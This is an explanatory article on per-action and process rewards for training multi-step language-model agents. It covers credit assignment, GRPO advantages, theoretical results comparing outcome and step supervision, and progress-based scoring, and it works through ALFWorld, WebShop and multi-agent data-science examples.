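# Per-action rewards in training multi-step language-model agents: credit assignment, sample efficiency and transfer

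## What is a per-action reward, and what problem does it address?

A per-action reward is a number that scores a single action of a language-model agent during training. It replaces or supplements the outcome reward, which scores only the final result of the task. An agent may take dozens of actions before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded, and the final result does not show which actions helped and which did harm. Working out how much each action contributed is called credit assignment. Li, Ren and Yan (2026) conclude in *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* that scoring every action "solves credit assignment, improves sample efficiency, and generalizes across domains", where sample efficiency is the performance gained per unit of training experience. These are three separate claims, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

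### Agents, rollouts and teams

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers turn the model into an agent by running it in a loop. The model receives an observation, which is text describing the task and the current situation, and responds with an action. An action is one complete output, such as a message or a tool call (for example, a request to run a program or query a search engine). Software executes the action and returns the result as the next observation. The loop continues until the agent finishes, fails or reaches its action limit. One full run of the loop is a rollout. Researchers also call a rollout a "trajectory" or "episode", and an action a "step" or "turn".

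Much of the research on training agents uses two simulated environments. *ALFWorld* (2020) turns household chores from a simulated 3D home into text games. In an example from *Multi$^2$* (2026), the agent has to clean a spatula and put it on the dining table. It uses text commands to walk to a place, pick up an object or use an appliance, and it succeeds only if it completes the full instruction. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a mock online store with 1.18 million real products. The agent receives a shopping request in plain English, types searches, clicks on products and chooses options such as size and colour. The rollout ends when the agent buys something or reaches the step limit (*Coarse-to-Fine Grounded Memory for LLM Agent Planning*, 2025).

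In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) define a task's horizon as the number of actions it requires, whatever system attempts it. Horizons vary widely. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) puts ALFWorld and WebShop at about 5 to 20 actions and 5,000 to 30,000 tokens per rollout. For SWE-bench, where the agent must resolve reported problems in real software projects, the range is 20 to more than 100 actions and 100,000 to over 500,000 tokens. By comparison, a model answering a grade-school mathematics question produces one output of a few hundred tokens.

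Developers can also split a task among several agents that pass work on to each other. Li and colleagues trained a team of this kind on data-science problems, in which the team receives a table of training data and has to make predictions for a table of test data. Three agents work in a fixed order:

- The data engineer cleans both tables and saves them as files, including one called `X_test.pkl` with the prepared test data (at most 3 actions).
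- The modeler trains a predictive model on the prepared training data and saves it (at most 5 actions).
- The analyst loads the model and `X_test.pkl`, makes the predictions and writes them to a submission file (at most 2 actions).

Suppose the data engineer prepares everything properly but never saves `X_test.pkl`. The modeler does not need that file to train and produces a good model. The analyst's script then crashes when it tries to load the file. The task fails because there is no submission, and the error message appears in the analyst's work even though the data engineer caused the fault.

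### How training turns a reward into a change

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, receives rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. The usual approach for language models is the policy gradient. "Policy" is the name for the model considered as a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. The algorithm moves the parameters in this direction:

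$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $J$ for the expected reward. The term $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of action $a_t$ given $s_t$, which is everything the agent has seen so far. The gradient of its logarithm is the change in parameters that would make this action more likely. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the action did than some reference level. It sets the size and sign of that change, so an action with a negative advantage becomes less likely.

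The update then depends on how $A_t$ is computed. REINFORCE, the oldest version of the method, uses the reward of the whole rollout for every action in it. If success earns 1 and failure 0, each success makes all of its actions more likely and a failure changes nothing. Subtracting a reference level, called the baseline, lets the model learn from failures too. With a baseline of 0.5, a success counts as +0.5 and a failure as −0.5. A baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the average direction of the update unchanged and can make the update much less noisy. But as Zhang points out, subtracting one baseline from the reward of the whole rollout does not distinguish between actions, because they all still get the same value.

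Choosing a good baseline used to require a second model, often about as large as the first, whose job was to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has since become a common starting point for training agents. GRPO samples a group of $G$ attempts at the same task and compares their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ with each other:

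$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The group mean serves as the baseline, and dividing by the standard deviation puts tasks on a common scale. Every token of attempt $i$ receives the same advantage $A_i$. In the original experiments, an attempt was one written answer to a mathematics question, and each question had 64 answers. For agents, an attempt is a whole rollout, so all the actions in it share one advantage.

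The division is the less settled part of the formula. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that it inflates the advantages on tasks where nearly all attempts end the same way. Some researchers leave it out for this reason, which gives less weight to hard tasks that only a few attempts solve. Zhang's survey also gives GRPO without it, so the name "GRPO" may refer to slightly different computations in different papers.

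### One reward for the rollout, or one for each action

In the missing-file example, the team might attempt the same task four times. Three attempts succeed and earn 1, and the fourth earns 0 because the data engineer forgets the file. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each successful attempt has an advantage of about +0.58 and the failed one about −1.73. Training on the outcome alone applies the same negative advantage to the modeler's good work in the failed attempt as to the engineer's omission, making both less likely. It also makes any sloppy action in the successful attempts more likely.

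Per-action rewards give each action its own score. The scores in the right-hand column below are invented to illustrate the contrast such a method aims for.

| Action in the failed rollout | Advantage from the outcome | Per-action reward (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Data engineer inspects the tables | −1.73 | 7 |
| Data engineer cleans the data but does not save `X_test.pkl` | −1.73 | 2 |
| Modeler trains and saves a good model | −1.73 | 8 |
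| Analyst's script crashes on the missing file | −1.73 | 5 |

These scores come from a scorer, which may be a trained model, a prompted language model, a fixed rule or a statistical estimate. A trained or prompted model that scores intermediate steps is called a process reward model (PRM). In MAPPA, a method by Li and colleagues, the scorer is a large language model called a "coach". It receives an agent's role, input, action and any tool output, and scores the action from 0 to 10.

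Under the coach's instructions, the data engineer is at fault if the analyst's script fails because `X_test.pkl` does not exist. Li and colleagues describe the result as a low score for the upstream agent and no blame for the downstream one. Their scoring guide is harsher on the downstream agent, since it gives 2 to 3 points out of 10 to code that "crashed due to upstream failures". The analyst also bears some responsibility, because its own instructions are to check the list of available files before loading anything and to report what is missing. Even when the source of a failure is this clear, someone has to decide how to divide the blame, and that decision affects training through the scores.

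### Credit over time and credit across agents

In the example, asking which of the data engineer's actions went wrong (the first look at the data, the cleaning, or the final save) is different from asking which of the three agents caused the failure. *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Prompt Optimization* (2026) uses "temporal credit" for the rounds of a rollout and "structural credit" for the roles in a team. Only the temporal question applies to a single agent in ALFWorld, and mainly the structural one applies to a team in which every agent acts exactly once. Both apply to most teams that use tools.

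A scorer can get one of the two questions right and the other wrong. It might correctly trace the failure to the data engineer but then mark down all of the engineer's actions, including the useful ones. Or it might find the exact line in the analyst's log where the script crashed but never check what the engineer left undone. Per-action rewards combine both answers into one number, and a rise in the team's success rate after training doesn't show which question the scorer got right.

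Zhang (2026) surveyed training methods for agent teams in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, sorting 84 works by the smallest unit that receives a reward or credit signal. The unit was a whole agent in 23 works, a single turn in 5 and a message between agents in 2. Zhang selected the works by hand, so the counts may not represent the field, but they suggest that assigning credit among agents has had more attention than assigning it among the actions of each agent in a team.

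### Where the idea comes from

Minsky (1961) described this problem in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, using the example of a machine that plays chess or checkers, where a win or a loss follows a vast number of internal decisions. He asked, "how can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?" He argued that dividing the credit equally works only if the decisions are largely independent of each other. As a cautionary example, he cited a machine built by Friedberg that assembled programs of 64 instructions at random and reinforced the individual instructions whenever a program worked. It solved some extremely simple problems, but took around a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky favoured rewarding subgoals achieved along the way. He also admired Samuel's checkers program, which got a learning signal from every move, in effect a per-action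 reward, by comparing its immediate evaluation of a position with what it found by looking several moves ahead.

For language models, the idea returned in work on mathematics, where a step is a line of written reasoning that a person can check. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared feedback on each step with feedback on the final answer alone, using grade-school word problems. The two approaches led to similar rates of wrong final answers, but the reasoning differed. Among problems with a correct final answer, models trained only on answer correctness still had a faulty step in at least 12.4% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a model trained on step scores. However, a matched model, trained with a scorer that had learned only from final answers, did just as well, at 3.4%. The human step labels were therefore not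 clearly responsible for the improvement, and the error estimates were noisy.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, then collected about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to harder, competition-style problems. A scorer trained on these labels picked the best of many candidate solutions and reached 78.2% correct on a test sample, well ahead of a scorer trained on outcomes. In a smaller comparison on identical data, step labels also gave better results at every amount of data tried. Lightman and colleagues believe this is because step labels make credit assignment easier. They show where a mistake is, whereas a scorer given only a label of "wrong" on a whole solution has to work that out. The paper did not test this explanation separately. It also did not use the scorer to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the result concerns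 how to build a good judge rather than how to train a good agent.

Researchers began applying step scores to agents within two years. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) trained small models with step scores on ALFWorld and reported that they outperformed the much larger GPT-4o. MAPPA extended the approach to teams of agents in January 2026. By the end of July 2026, Zhang's credit-assignment survey listed 56 core methods, of which 31 dealt wholly or partly with agents and 4 with teams.

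*AgentPRM* (2025) points out that an action in a web shop or a game has no clear-cut correctness. This difficulty is mostly absent in mathematics, where a line of algebra is right or wrong when the model writes it. Whether an agent's search query was good depends on what the search returns, and sometimes on what the agent does with the results ten actions later.

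## Why does one reward at the end teach so little?

An invented task shows that we learn little about any one action from the outcome of a rollout, and could learn much more if each action had its own score.

### Ten decisions and one result

Suppose a task consists of ten decisions. The agent gets each one right with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and succeeds only if all ten are right. Its success rate is $0.8^{10}$, or 10.7%. A failed rollout still contains on average about 7.8 right decisions and 2.2 wrong ones, but training on the outcome alone gives all ten the same negative advantage.

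Over many rollouts, this still improves the agent, because wrong decisions occur only in failures, while right ones also occur in successes. With the success rate as the baseline, a right decision has an average advantage of about +0.03 and a wrong one about −0.11. But nine other decisions also affect each result. The outcome of a single rollout has a standard deviation of 0.31, more than twice the gap between the two averages, so the training algorithm needs many rollouts to distinguish right decisions from wrong ones.

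The correlation between one decision being right and the whole rollout succeeding measures the strength of this signal. A correlation of 1 would mean that the outcome reveals exactly whether the decision was right, and 0 that it reveals nothing. For $n$ independent decisions, each right with probability $p$, the correlation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p^{\,n-1}(1-p)}{1-p^{\,n}}}$$

which comes to 0.17 for ten decisions at 80%.

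If a scorer also labels every decision as right or wrong, and its labels are correct 80% of the time for right and wrong decisions alike, the correlation between a decision and its label is 0.51. The number of rollouts needed to detect a relationship grows roughly with the inverse square of the correlation, so the labels reduce that number by a factor of about nine.

This advantage depends on the quality of the labels. If they are correct only 61% of the time, they carry no more information about a decision than the outcome does. Overall accuracy can also be misleading. A scorer that labeled every decision in this task as correct would be accurate 80% of the time, but the agent would learn nothing from it.

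The table repeats the calculation for a shorter and a longer task, with the agent and the scorer both still at 80%.

| Decisions in the task | Success rate | Groups of eight rollouts that all fail | Correlation of one decision with success | Factor by which labels reduce the rollouts needed | Label accuracy at which the advantage vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.8% | 4% | 0.35 | 2 | 71% |
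| 10 | 10.7% | 40% | 0.17 | 9 | 61% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 91% | 0.05 | 91 | 53% |

Many agent tasks are longer than this. Zhang cites a software-engineering setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns. If all 64 had to be right, an agent would need to get each one right 98.9% of the time to succeed in half of its attempts. Real tasks usually allow some mistakes. An agent in ALFWorld that opens the wrong cabinet can close it and try another, so it succeeds more often than the formula predicts. But a mistake the agent can repair affects the outcome less, so it is even harder to detect from successes and failures.

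The calculation also assumes that the scorer's errors are random and so average out over many rollouts, which systematic errors do not. Suppose the scorer scores eight of the ten decisions correctly and always rates the wrong option higher in the other two. Its labels are still correct 80% of the time, however often the agent tries each option. But an agent that learned to maximize this scorer's rewards would get the same two decisions wrong every time and never complete the task, and more training would make that failure more certain. The outcome reward is much noisier, but it does not systematically favor wrong decisions.

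### Groups in which every rollout ends the same way

If all the rollouts in a GRPO group succeed or all of them fail, every reward equals the group mean and every advantage is zero. With a success rate of $p$ and $G$ rollouts in a group, the probability of such a same-outcome group is

$$p^{G} + (1-p)^{G}$$

For the ten-decision task and groups of eight, this is about 40%, almost entirely from groups in which every attempt fails. These groups contain plenty of right and wrong decisions, but GRPO cannot use them. The 40% and the weak correlation both come from the same shortage of successes, so they should not be counted as separate losses.

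Larger groups help, since with 64 rollouts per task, fewer than one group in a thousand would fail entirely. But this takes eight times as many rollouts, and each may involve dozens of model calls and tool runs. The problem also returns once the agent becomes good at a task. At a 90% success rate, all eight rollouts succeed in 43% of groups, compared with fewer than 1% at a 50% success rate.

Same-outcome groups are common. *My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that they made up 59–64% of training groups in preliminary runs on ALFWorld. In a later comparison with eight rollouts per task, GRPO got a usable signal from 41% of groups. ALFWorld's tasks differ in difficulty, so an agent with a middling average success rate can still fail some tasks every time and solve others every time. If every task were equally hard, a same-outcome share of around 60% would require a success rate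 of about 6% or 94%.

At the start of training, most rollouts fail. In *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 16 tasks at a time, with a group of eight rollouts for each. In the first iteration, all rollouts failed in 9 of the 16 ALFWorld groups and 14 of the 16 WebShop groups. These counts are roughly what the model's success rates before training would predict. It succeeded in 7.6% of ALFWorld episodes and 4.4% of WebShop episodes, which would give about 8.5 and 11 failed groups if all tasks were equally hard. The counts are small and come from a single iteration, but they show how little GRPO can learn from when a weak model starts on a hard task.

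The model could still learn to write valid commands from the failed groups in that experiment, because the training software subtracts 0.1 from the reward of any step whose output is not a valid action. But it could not learn from those groups which valid commands were useful. Both research teams address this by scoring individual actions. Zhu and colleagues use the agent's own diagnosis of its errors, while Fan and colleagues use a separate model's estimate of whether each step made progress.

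Training on whole-rollout rewards may also make agents repetitive. *RAGEN* (2025) trained agents on small games with such rewards and found that varied reasoning gave way to a few stock patterns as training went on. One possible reason is that a success raises the probability of everything in the rollout, including phrases and habits that had nothing to do with it. Other features of the training could also explain the result.

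In a more direct comparison by Fan and colleagues, ALFWorld agents trained with GRPO returned to places they had already visited far more often than they went to new ones. When the task was to put a hot cup in a cabinet, the GRPO agent found a cup late and carried it around without heating it until its 50 steps ran out. Agents trained with an added score for every step mostly went to new places, and one of them finished the same task in nine steps. However, the scorer's instructions listed repeated actions and needless returns to searched places as lack of progress. The step scores therefore gave the agents new information about good behaviour as well as dividing the old information more finely, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

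### Can a better algorithm recover the missing information?

The weakness may lie in how GRPO uses outcomes rather than in the outcomes themselves. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) make the main theoretical case for this view. They prove that learning from total rewards is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps, if the data cover the relevant actions well enough.

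A small example shows how totals can reveal the value of single steps. Suppose an agent makes two choices, each of which earns a hidden number of points. It can search or browse, and then buy or go back. Three recorded rollouts have these totals:

- Search, then buy: 3 points.
- Search, then go back: 1 point.
- Browse, then buy: 2 points.

The two rollouts that begin with a search differ only in the final choice, so buying is worth 2 points more than going back. The two that end with a purchase differ only in the first choice, so searching is worth 1 point more than browsing. The three totals therefore show which option is better at each step, and they also predict 0 points for browsing and then going back, which the agent never tried.

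With many steps and noisy data, least squares does the same job. The learner considers a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions, each of which assigns a reward $r(s_h, a_h)$ to every action $a_h$ in every situation $s_h$. It picks the candidate whose step rewards add up most closely to the recorded totals $R$:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{(\tau, R)} \left( \sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h) - R \right)^2$$

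Here $\tau$ is a recorded rollout and $H$ is the number of steps. Theorem 1 bounds the error that results from using $\hat r$ in place of the true step rewards. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every policy $\pi$,

$$\left| J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi) \right| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathsf{sa}}(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{off}})\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{|\mathcal{D}_O|}}$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the policy's true expected total reward, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the estimate based on the recovered step rewards. $|\mathcal{D}_O|$ is the number of recorded rollouts, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, and $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor. For the bound to hold, the candidates must include the true reward function, and the total reward must be the sum of the step rewards. Quadrupling the number of rollouts halves the bound on the error.

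The coefficient $C_{\mathsf{sa}}$ measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, at any step, of how often the policy $\pi$ takes an action in a given situation to how often $\pi_{\mathrm{off}}$, the policy that collected the data, did so. If the data contain few examples of what a good policy would do, the coefficient is large and the guarantee is weak.

Fitted rewards that are too high at one step and too low at the next can still give the right total. Jia and colleagues show that errors cannot often cancel this way if many rollouts pass through the same situations. When different beginnings lead to the same situation and different endings follow it, the errors would have to cancel in every combination of beginning and ending. The bound therefore depends on how well the data cover individual steps, even though the data contain only totals for whole rollouts.

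A learner can then use the recovered step rewards with any algorithm designed for data with step rewards. Jia and colleagues conclude that if step-by-step feedback works better in practice, this is probably because the algorithms are limited, not because the outcomes lack information.

GRPO is one such algorithm. It never fits step rewards or compares rollouts that share some actions and differ in others. Theorem 1 therefore gives no guarantee for GRPO and does not rule out large gains from adding per-action scores to it.

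Theorem 1 also compares outcomes with one particular kind of step reward, the environment's true reward for each step. In ALFWorld and WebShop, these rewards are zero for every action but the last, so they give a learner no more information than the outcome alone. When MAPPA's coach gives 7 out of 10 for inspecting the tables, it adds a judgment of how much the action will help later. The theorem does not cover such judgments, whether good or bad.

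In the same paper, Jia and colleagues also analyse scoring each action by its exact advantage under some fixed policy, meaning how much the action raises or lowers the expected final reward if that policy takes over afterwards. They prove that a policy that maximises the total of these scores is also the best policy for the original task. Scoring an action by the expected final reward alone, without subtracting the reward expected before the action, can produce a worse policy. In practice a scorer can only estimate the advantage, for example by running extra rollouts from the middle of the task, and the guarantee weakens as the estimates get worse.

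Language-model agents pose a further problem for the coverage condition. If the data in the ten-decision task come from an agent that is right 80% of the time, an agent that is always right is 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as likely to make the right choice at each step, however long the task is. For whole rollouts these ratios multiply, to 9.3 over ten decisions, about 70,000 over 50 and about five billion over 100. Theorem 1 is valuable because it depends only on the single-step ratio. But when a language model's situation includes everything it has seen so far, the last situation contains the entire rollout, and the two ratios become essentially the same. Jia and colleagues point this out for models that treat each token as an action. The smaller ratio applies only if a compact description, such as the position of every object in the house, is enough to determine what happens next and what reward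 follows.

### When success is not a sum of steps

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, work out more exactly what a learner loses when it sees only the final result. For rewards that add up, the price is one extra factor of $H$. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible total, a learner that sees only totals needs on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ rollouts, compared with an earlier lower bound of $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ for data with step rewards. (Ren and Xie let the maximum total grow with the number of steps, so these exponents are not directly comparable with those in Theorem 1.)

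Learning that is "no harder up to polynomial factors" can therefore still be much more expensive in practice. For a task of 50 steps, one factor of $H$ means 50 times as many rollouts, and the developer pays for each one. These are worst-case rates, so they do not predict the saving on any particular task.

Learning takes many more rollouts when success requires every step to be right, as in the ten-decision task. The step results are then multiplied rather than added, so one wrong step makes the final reward zero. Ren and Xie construct tasks in which each right action appears in at least half of the recorded rollouts, yet any method that learns from outcomes alone may need a number of rollouts that grows like $2^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps. Their bound implies that a learner needs more than 256 rollouts for ten steps, and more than 262,000 for 20, to be sure of coming within 12.5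 percentage points of the best success rate. Almost no rollout contains all the right actions together, and the rest earn zero however many steps they get right.

In the two-choice example, suppose the agent succeeds only by searching and then buying. The three other combinations all earn 0, so a learner that has seen only those three can't tell that two of them included one correct action.

This is consistent with the theorem of Jia and colleagues. An all-or-nothing outcome can count as a sum of step rewards if the final step earns the whole reward, but the final situation must then include a record of all the earlier decisions, which makes the coverage ratio grow exponentially with the number of steps. If that record is left out, the outcome is a product and the theorem does not apply. In both cases, the amount of data the learner needs grows exponentially.

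How much a model can learn from a single reward at the end depends on how often it already succeeds. A model that chooses at random between two options at each step completes a ten-decision task once in about 1,000 attempts. A model that chooses correctly 80% of the time completes it once in about nine, which gives GRPO some successes to learn from. At 50 decisions, the same model succeeds once in about 70,000 attempts. Outcome training can therefore work well when the model already succeeds fairly often, but it becomes impractical for long tasks that the model almost never completes.

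Multiplying the success rates of individual steps also creates a problem for per-action rewards. In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) gives the example of a process with 100 steps, each right 99% of the time. On average 99 steps are right, but all 100 are right in only 37% of runs. A training method that adds up step scores would rate this process as nearly perfect, so it can favour work that is mostly correct over work that succeeds.

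### Learning while acting, and signals that fade

Theorem 1 applies to a fixed collection of recorded rollouts. Agents usually train online, repeatedly generating new rollouts with the current model and learning from them. The actions they try therefore affect what they can learn later.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to this setting. Its algorithm needs on the order of $C_{\mathrm{cov}} H^3/\varepsilon^2$ rollouts, apart from a factor for the complexity of the candidate functions. The coefficient $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ measures how well the best single dataset could cover everything the possible policies might do. Under this coverage condition, learning from total rewards takes only about $H$ times as many rollouts as a comparable method that uses step rewards.

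Unlike GRPO, the algorithm fits the step rewards and the long-term values of actions together. Among the combinations that fit the data, it favours those that predict a high reward, then tries out the corresponding policy. Chen and colleagues show that fitting the rewards first and choosing a policy afterwards, as the offline recipe does, can fail online. A poor reward estimate can keep the agent in places where it never gathers the data that would correct the estimate, and in the worst case no number of rollouts is enough.

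They also construct two-step tasks in which the reward depends on $d$ features of the situation and the action. A learner needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ rollouts if it receives a reward for each step, but a number that grows exponentially with $d$ if it receives only the total. A short task can therefore be as hard to learn from outcomes as a long one if the total conceals a complicated reward function that separate step rewards would have made easy to learn.

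Emadi studies a different way for information to disappear. In the ten-decision task, the first and the last decision have the same correlation with success, because no later decision can repair or hide a mistake. In many real processes, later steps blur the effect of earlier ones. Emadi assumes that after each step, at most a fraction $\eta$ of the statistical difference between a good and a bad earlier step remains, with $\eta$ below 1. The difference that is visible in the outcome then shrinks exponentially with distance from the end. To tell whether step $t$ was good or bad with a total error of at most $\epsilon$, a learner needs at least

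$$n \ge \frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

outcomes, where $\Delta^2$ is the size of the difference right after the step. In Emadi's example, with $\Delta^2 = 0.1$, a million outcomes are enough to judge steps up to about 110 places before the end if $\eta$ is 0.9. If $\eta$ is 0.7, the limit is about 32 places.

Running more rollouts in parallel from the same point has limited benefit because their outcomes tend to be correlated. Emadi calculates that if the correlation is $\rho$, any number of rollouts is equivalent to at most $1/\rho$ independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, the limit is five.

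If good and bad versions of an early step lead to almost the same distribution of outcomes, getting the step right barely changes the current agent's chance of success, so the signal is weak partly because the step does not matter much yet. The bound therefore does not show that outcome training misses early steps that are decisive for the current agent. But the step may matter later, once the agent is good enough to use a strong start, and many small effects can add up over a long task. Emadi also notes that the setting falls outside the coverage condition of Jia and colleagues, since the coverage ratio grows exponentially with the number of steps.

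### How many labels does a judge need?

In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) argues theoretically that step labels reduce the number of labelled examples needed to train a verifier, a model that judges whether a chain of reasoning reaches the right answer. Guo claims that labelling all $n$ steps, rather than only the final answer, reduces that number by a factor on the order of $n/\log n$. If the constant factor is 1 and the logarithm is natural, the reduction is about 6.7-fold for 20 steps and 21.7-fold for 100.

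Feedback on intermediate steps has an advantage over feedback on final answers only if different models can reach the same answers by different steps. Guo argues that the learner then has to search for the step that went wrong, because final answers provide only indirect evidence of it. If the intermediate steps add no information beyond the answers, the advantage disappears.

The evidence for the exact ratio is weaker than the precise figures suggest. The theorem gives an upper bound on the error with step labels and a lower bound on the error with answer labels. Both are proportional to $n$ and fall with the number of examples at nearly the same rate, so their ratio is close to 1 when there are many examples. The bounds alone do not produce $n/\log n$, so the claim depends on the further argument that locating the faulty step is a search problem. Guo also acknowledges that the bounds are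 too loose to be useful for a modern language model with a realistic amount of training data.

In the only measurement, Guo found that step labels reduced the number of examples needed by a factor of 4.8 on a set of competition mathematics problems averaging 14.3 steps. The formula predicts 5.4, or 4.1 after a correction for label errors. The result roughly agrees with the formula, but it covers only one average length, so it cannot show how the advantage grows as chains get longer.

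The saving also depends on whether we count examples or labels, because an example with step labels contains one label for each step. With 20 steps per example, a verifier that needs 6.7 times fewer examples still needs about three times as many labels. This is a good tradeoff if rollouts are hard to generate and labels are easy to get, but a poor one if people have to write the labels.

Guo's result does not conflict with Theorem 1, as the thesis points out, because $n/\log n$ grows more slowly than $n$ and so falls within the polynomial factors that Jia and colleagues leave open. The two results also use different units, since Jia and colleagues count the rollouts needed to find a good policy and Guo counts the labelled examples needed to train a judge. Guo states that the ratio carries over directly to agents that receive a reward for each step, arguing that such rewards work like step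 labels. This analogy leaves out exploration and the way an agent's data change as it learns.

Outcome labels can sometimes teach a judge about individual steps without any step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a judge that writes out its thoughts about a piece of reasoning before predicting whether the outcome is correct. The paper proves that if the predictions are accurate and the outcome depends closely on whether the steps are right, the thoughts must contain information about the steps. The guarantee weakens if the judge can guess the outcome from superficial clues, or if the steps determine success only loosely. The second condition is a problem for many agent tasks, where an agent can take a wrong turn and still recover, or act sensibly throughout and fail because the object it needs was somewhere it had not yet searched.

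## Where do the scores for single actions come from?

When a sensible action makes no progress on the task, a scorer could reasonably rate it high or low. Existing methods rate such actions differently because they measure different things, and they also use different sources of information.

### Three things a score can measure

Suppose an agent in ALFWorld has to find a cup in a room with a closed cabinet, a closed drawer and a closed fridge. People usually keep cups in cabinets, but this cup is in the drawer, and the agent can't know that.

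If we restart the agent from this point many times, it opens the cabinet first in 60% of attempts, the drawer in 30% and the fridge in 10%. It completes the task in 40% of the attempts that begin with the cabinet, 100% of those that begin with the drawer and 20% of those that begin with the fridge, which is far from everything else. Its chance of success before it opens anything is therefore 0.6 × 40% + 0.3 × 100% + 0.1 × 20%, or 56%.

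The agent opens the cabinet and finds it empty. There are three ways to score this action:

- It was sensible given what the agent knew, since the cabinet was the likeliest place for a cup.
- It made success less likely. The chance fell from 56% to 40%, so the agent's progress was −16 percentage points.
- It was 20 points better than opening the fridge and 60 points worse than opening the drawer.

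The disagreement shrinks over many tasks. If most rooms have the cup in the cabinet, opening the cabinet raises the chance of success on average, so its progress scores end up higher. A judge can give the right score in the first room if it already knows where people keep cups, but will give the wrong score in every room if its ideas about kitchens are mistaken.

Progress is itself a comparison, because the 56% is an average over the agent's own options. It measures how much better the action was than what the agent usually does in that situation, which is the advantage:

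$$A^{\mu}(s,a) = Q^{\mu}(s,a) - V^{\mu}(s)$$

Here $\mu$ is the policy that continues the task after the action. $V^{\mu}(s)$ is the expected final reward in situation $s$ before the action, and $Q^{\mu}(s,a)$, the Q-function, is the expected final reward after taking action $a$ in that situation.

### Why score progress rather than promise?

The Q-function measures how promising the agent's position is after an action, and it is the easier quantity to estimate. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) argue for scoring progress instead, meaning how much the action changes the chance of success. Their work is on mathematical reasoning, but the argument applies to any task with several steps. Suppose one action lowers the chance of success from 90% to 80%, and another raises it from 20% to 50%. The harmful action has the higher Q-value, 0.8 against 0.5, because the agent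 was already in a good position. If the actions are scored by progress, the harmful one gets −0.1 and the helpful one gets +0.3.

Setlur and colleagues also argue that a different policy from the one in training, which they call the prover, should continue the attempt after the action. If the prover is the model being trained, its exact advantages lead on average to the same update as the outcome reward. A prover that always succeeds or always fails gives every action a progress of zero, so the prover must be neither too strong nor too weak. A weaker model can therefore be a useful prover for a stronger one, provided that its chance of success depends on the action just taken.

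A standard identity helps explain the result of Jia and colleagues that advantages are a valid process reward while Q-values can mislead. Each action's advantage is the expected reward after it minus the expected reward before it, and the position after one action is the position before the next. When we add up the advantages over a rollout, the intermediate terms cancel on average, leaving

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} A^{\mu}(s_t,a_t)\right] = J(\pi) - J(\mu)$$

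where $J$ is a policy's expected final reward. Since $J(\mu)$ does not depend on $\pi$, the policy with the highest total score is also the one with the highest expected reward. With Q-values, the intermediate terms do not cancel.

A two-step task shows the difference. The agent first chooses between a safe route and a hard route. On the safe route, it succeeds 90% of the time whatever it does next. On the hard route, it must then choose between a right action, which always succeeds, and a wrong one, which always fails. The policy $\mu$ makes both choices at random, so it succeeds 70% of the time overall.

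| Route | Promise at each step | Total promise | Progress at each step | Total progress | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.9, 0.9 | 1.8 | +0.2, 0 | +0.2 | 90% |
| Hard, then the right action | 0.5, 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.2, +0.5 | +0.3 | 100% |

Total promise is higher for the safe route, although the hard route with the right action succeeds more often. It also grows with the number of steps, so an agent could increase it by staying longer in a good position.

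The guarantee applies to the total over the rollout. An algorithm that credits each action only with its own score would avoid the hard route, because that route's first step scores −0.2. The resulting policy would succeed 90% of the time, which is better than $\mu$ but not the best possible.

### Estimating progress from outcomes

The most direct way to measure progress is to save the environment before and after an action, let an agent continue many times from each point, and compare the success rates. This needs no human labels or trained scorer, but it takes a lot of computation. In the cup example, reducing the standard error of the difference to 8 percentage points, half the size of the effect, takes about 76 continuations from each point. Scoring every action in a 20-action rollout this way would take about 1,500 continuations, totaling some 16,000 actions.

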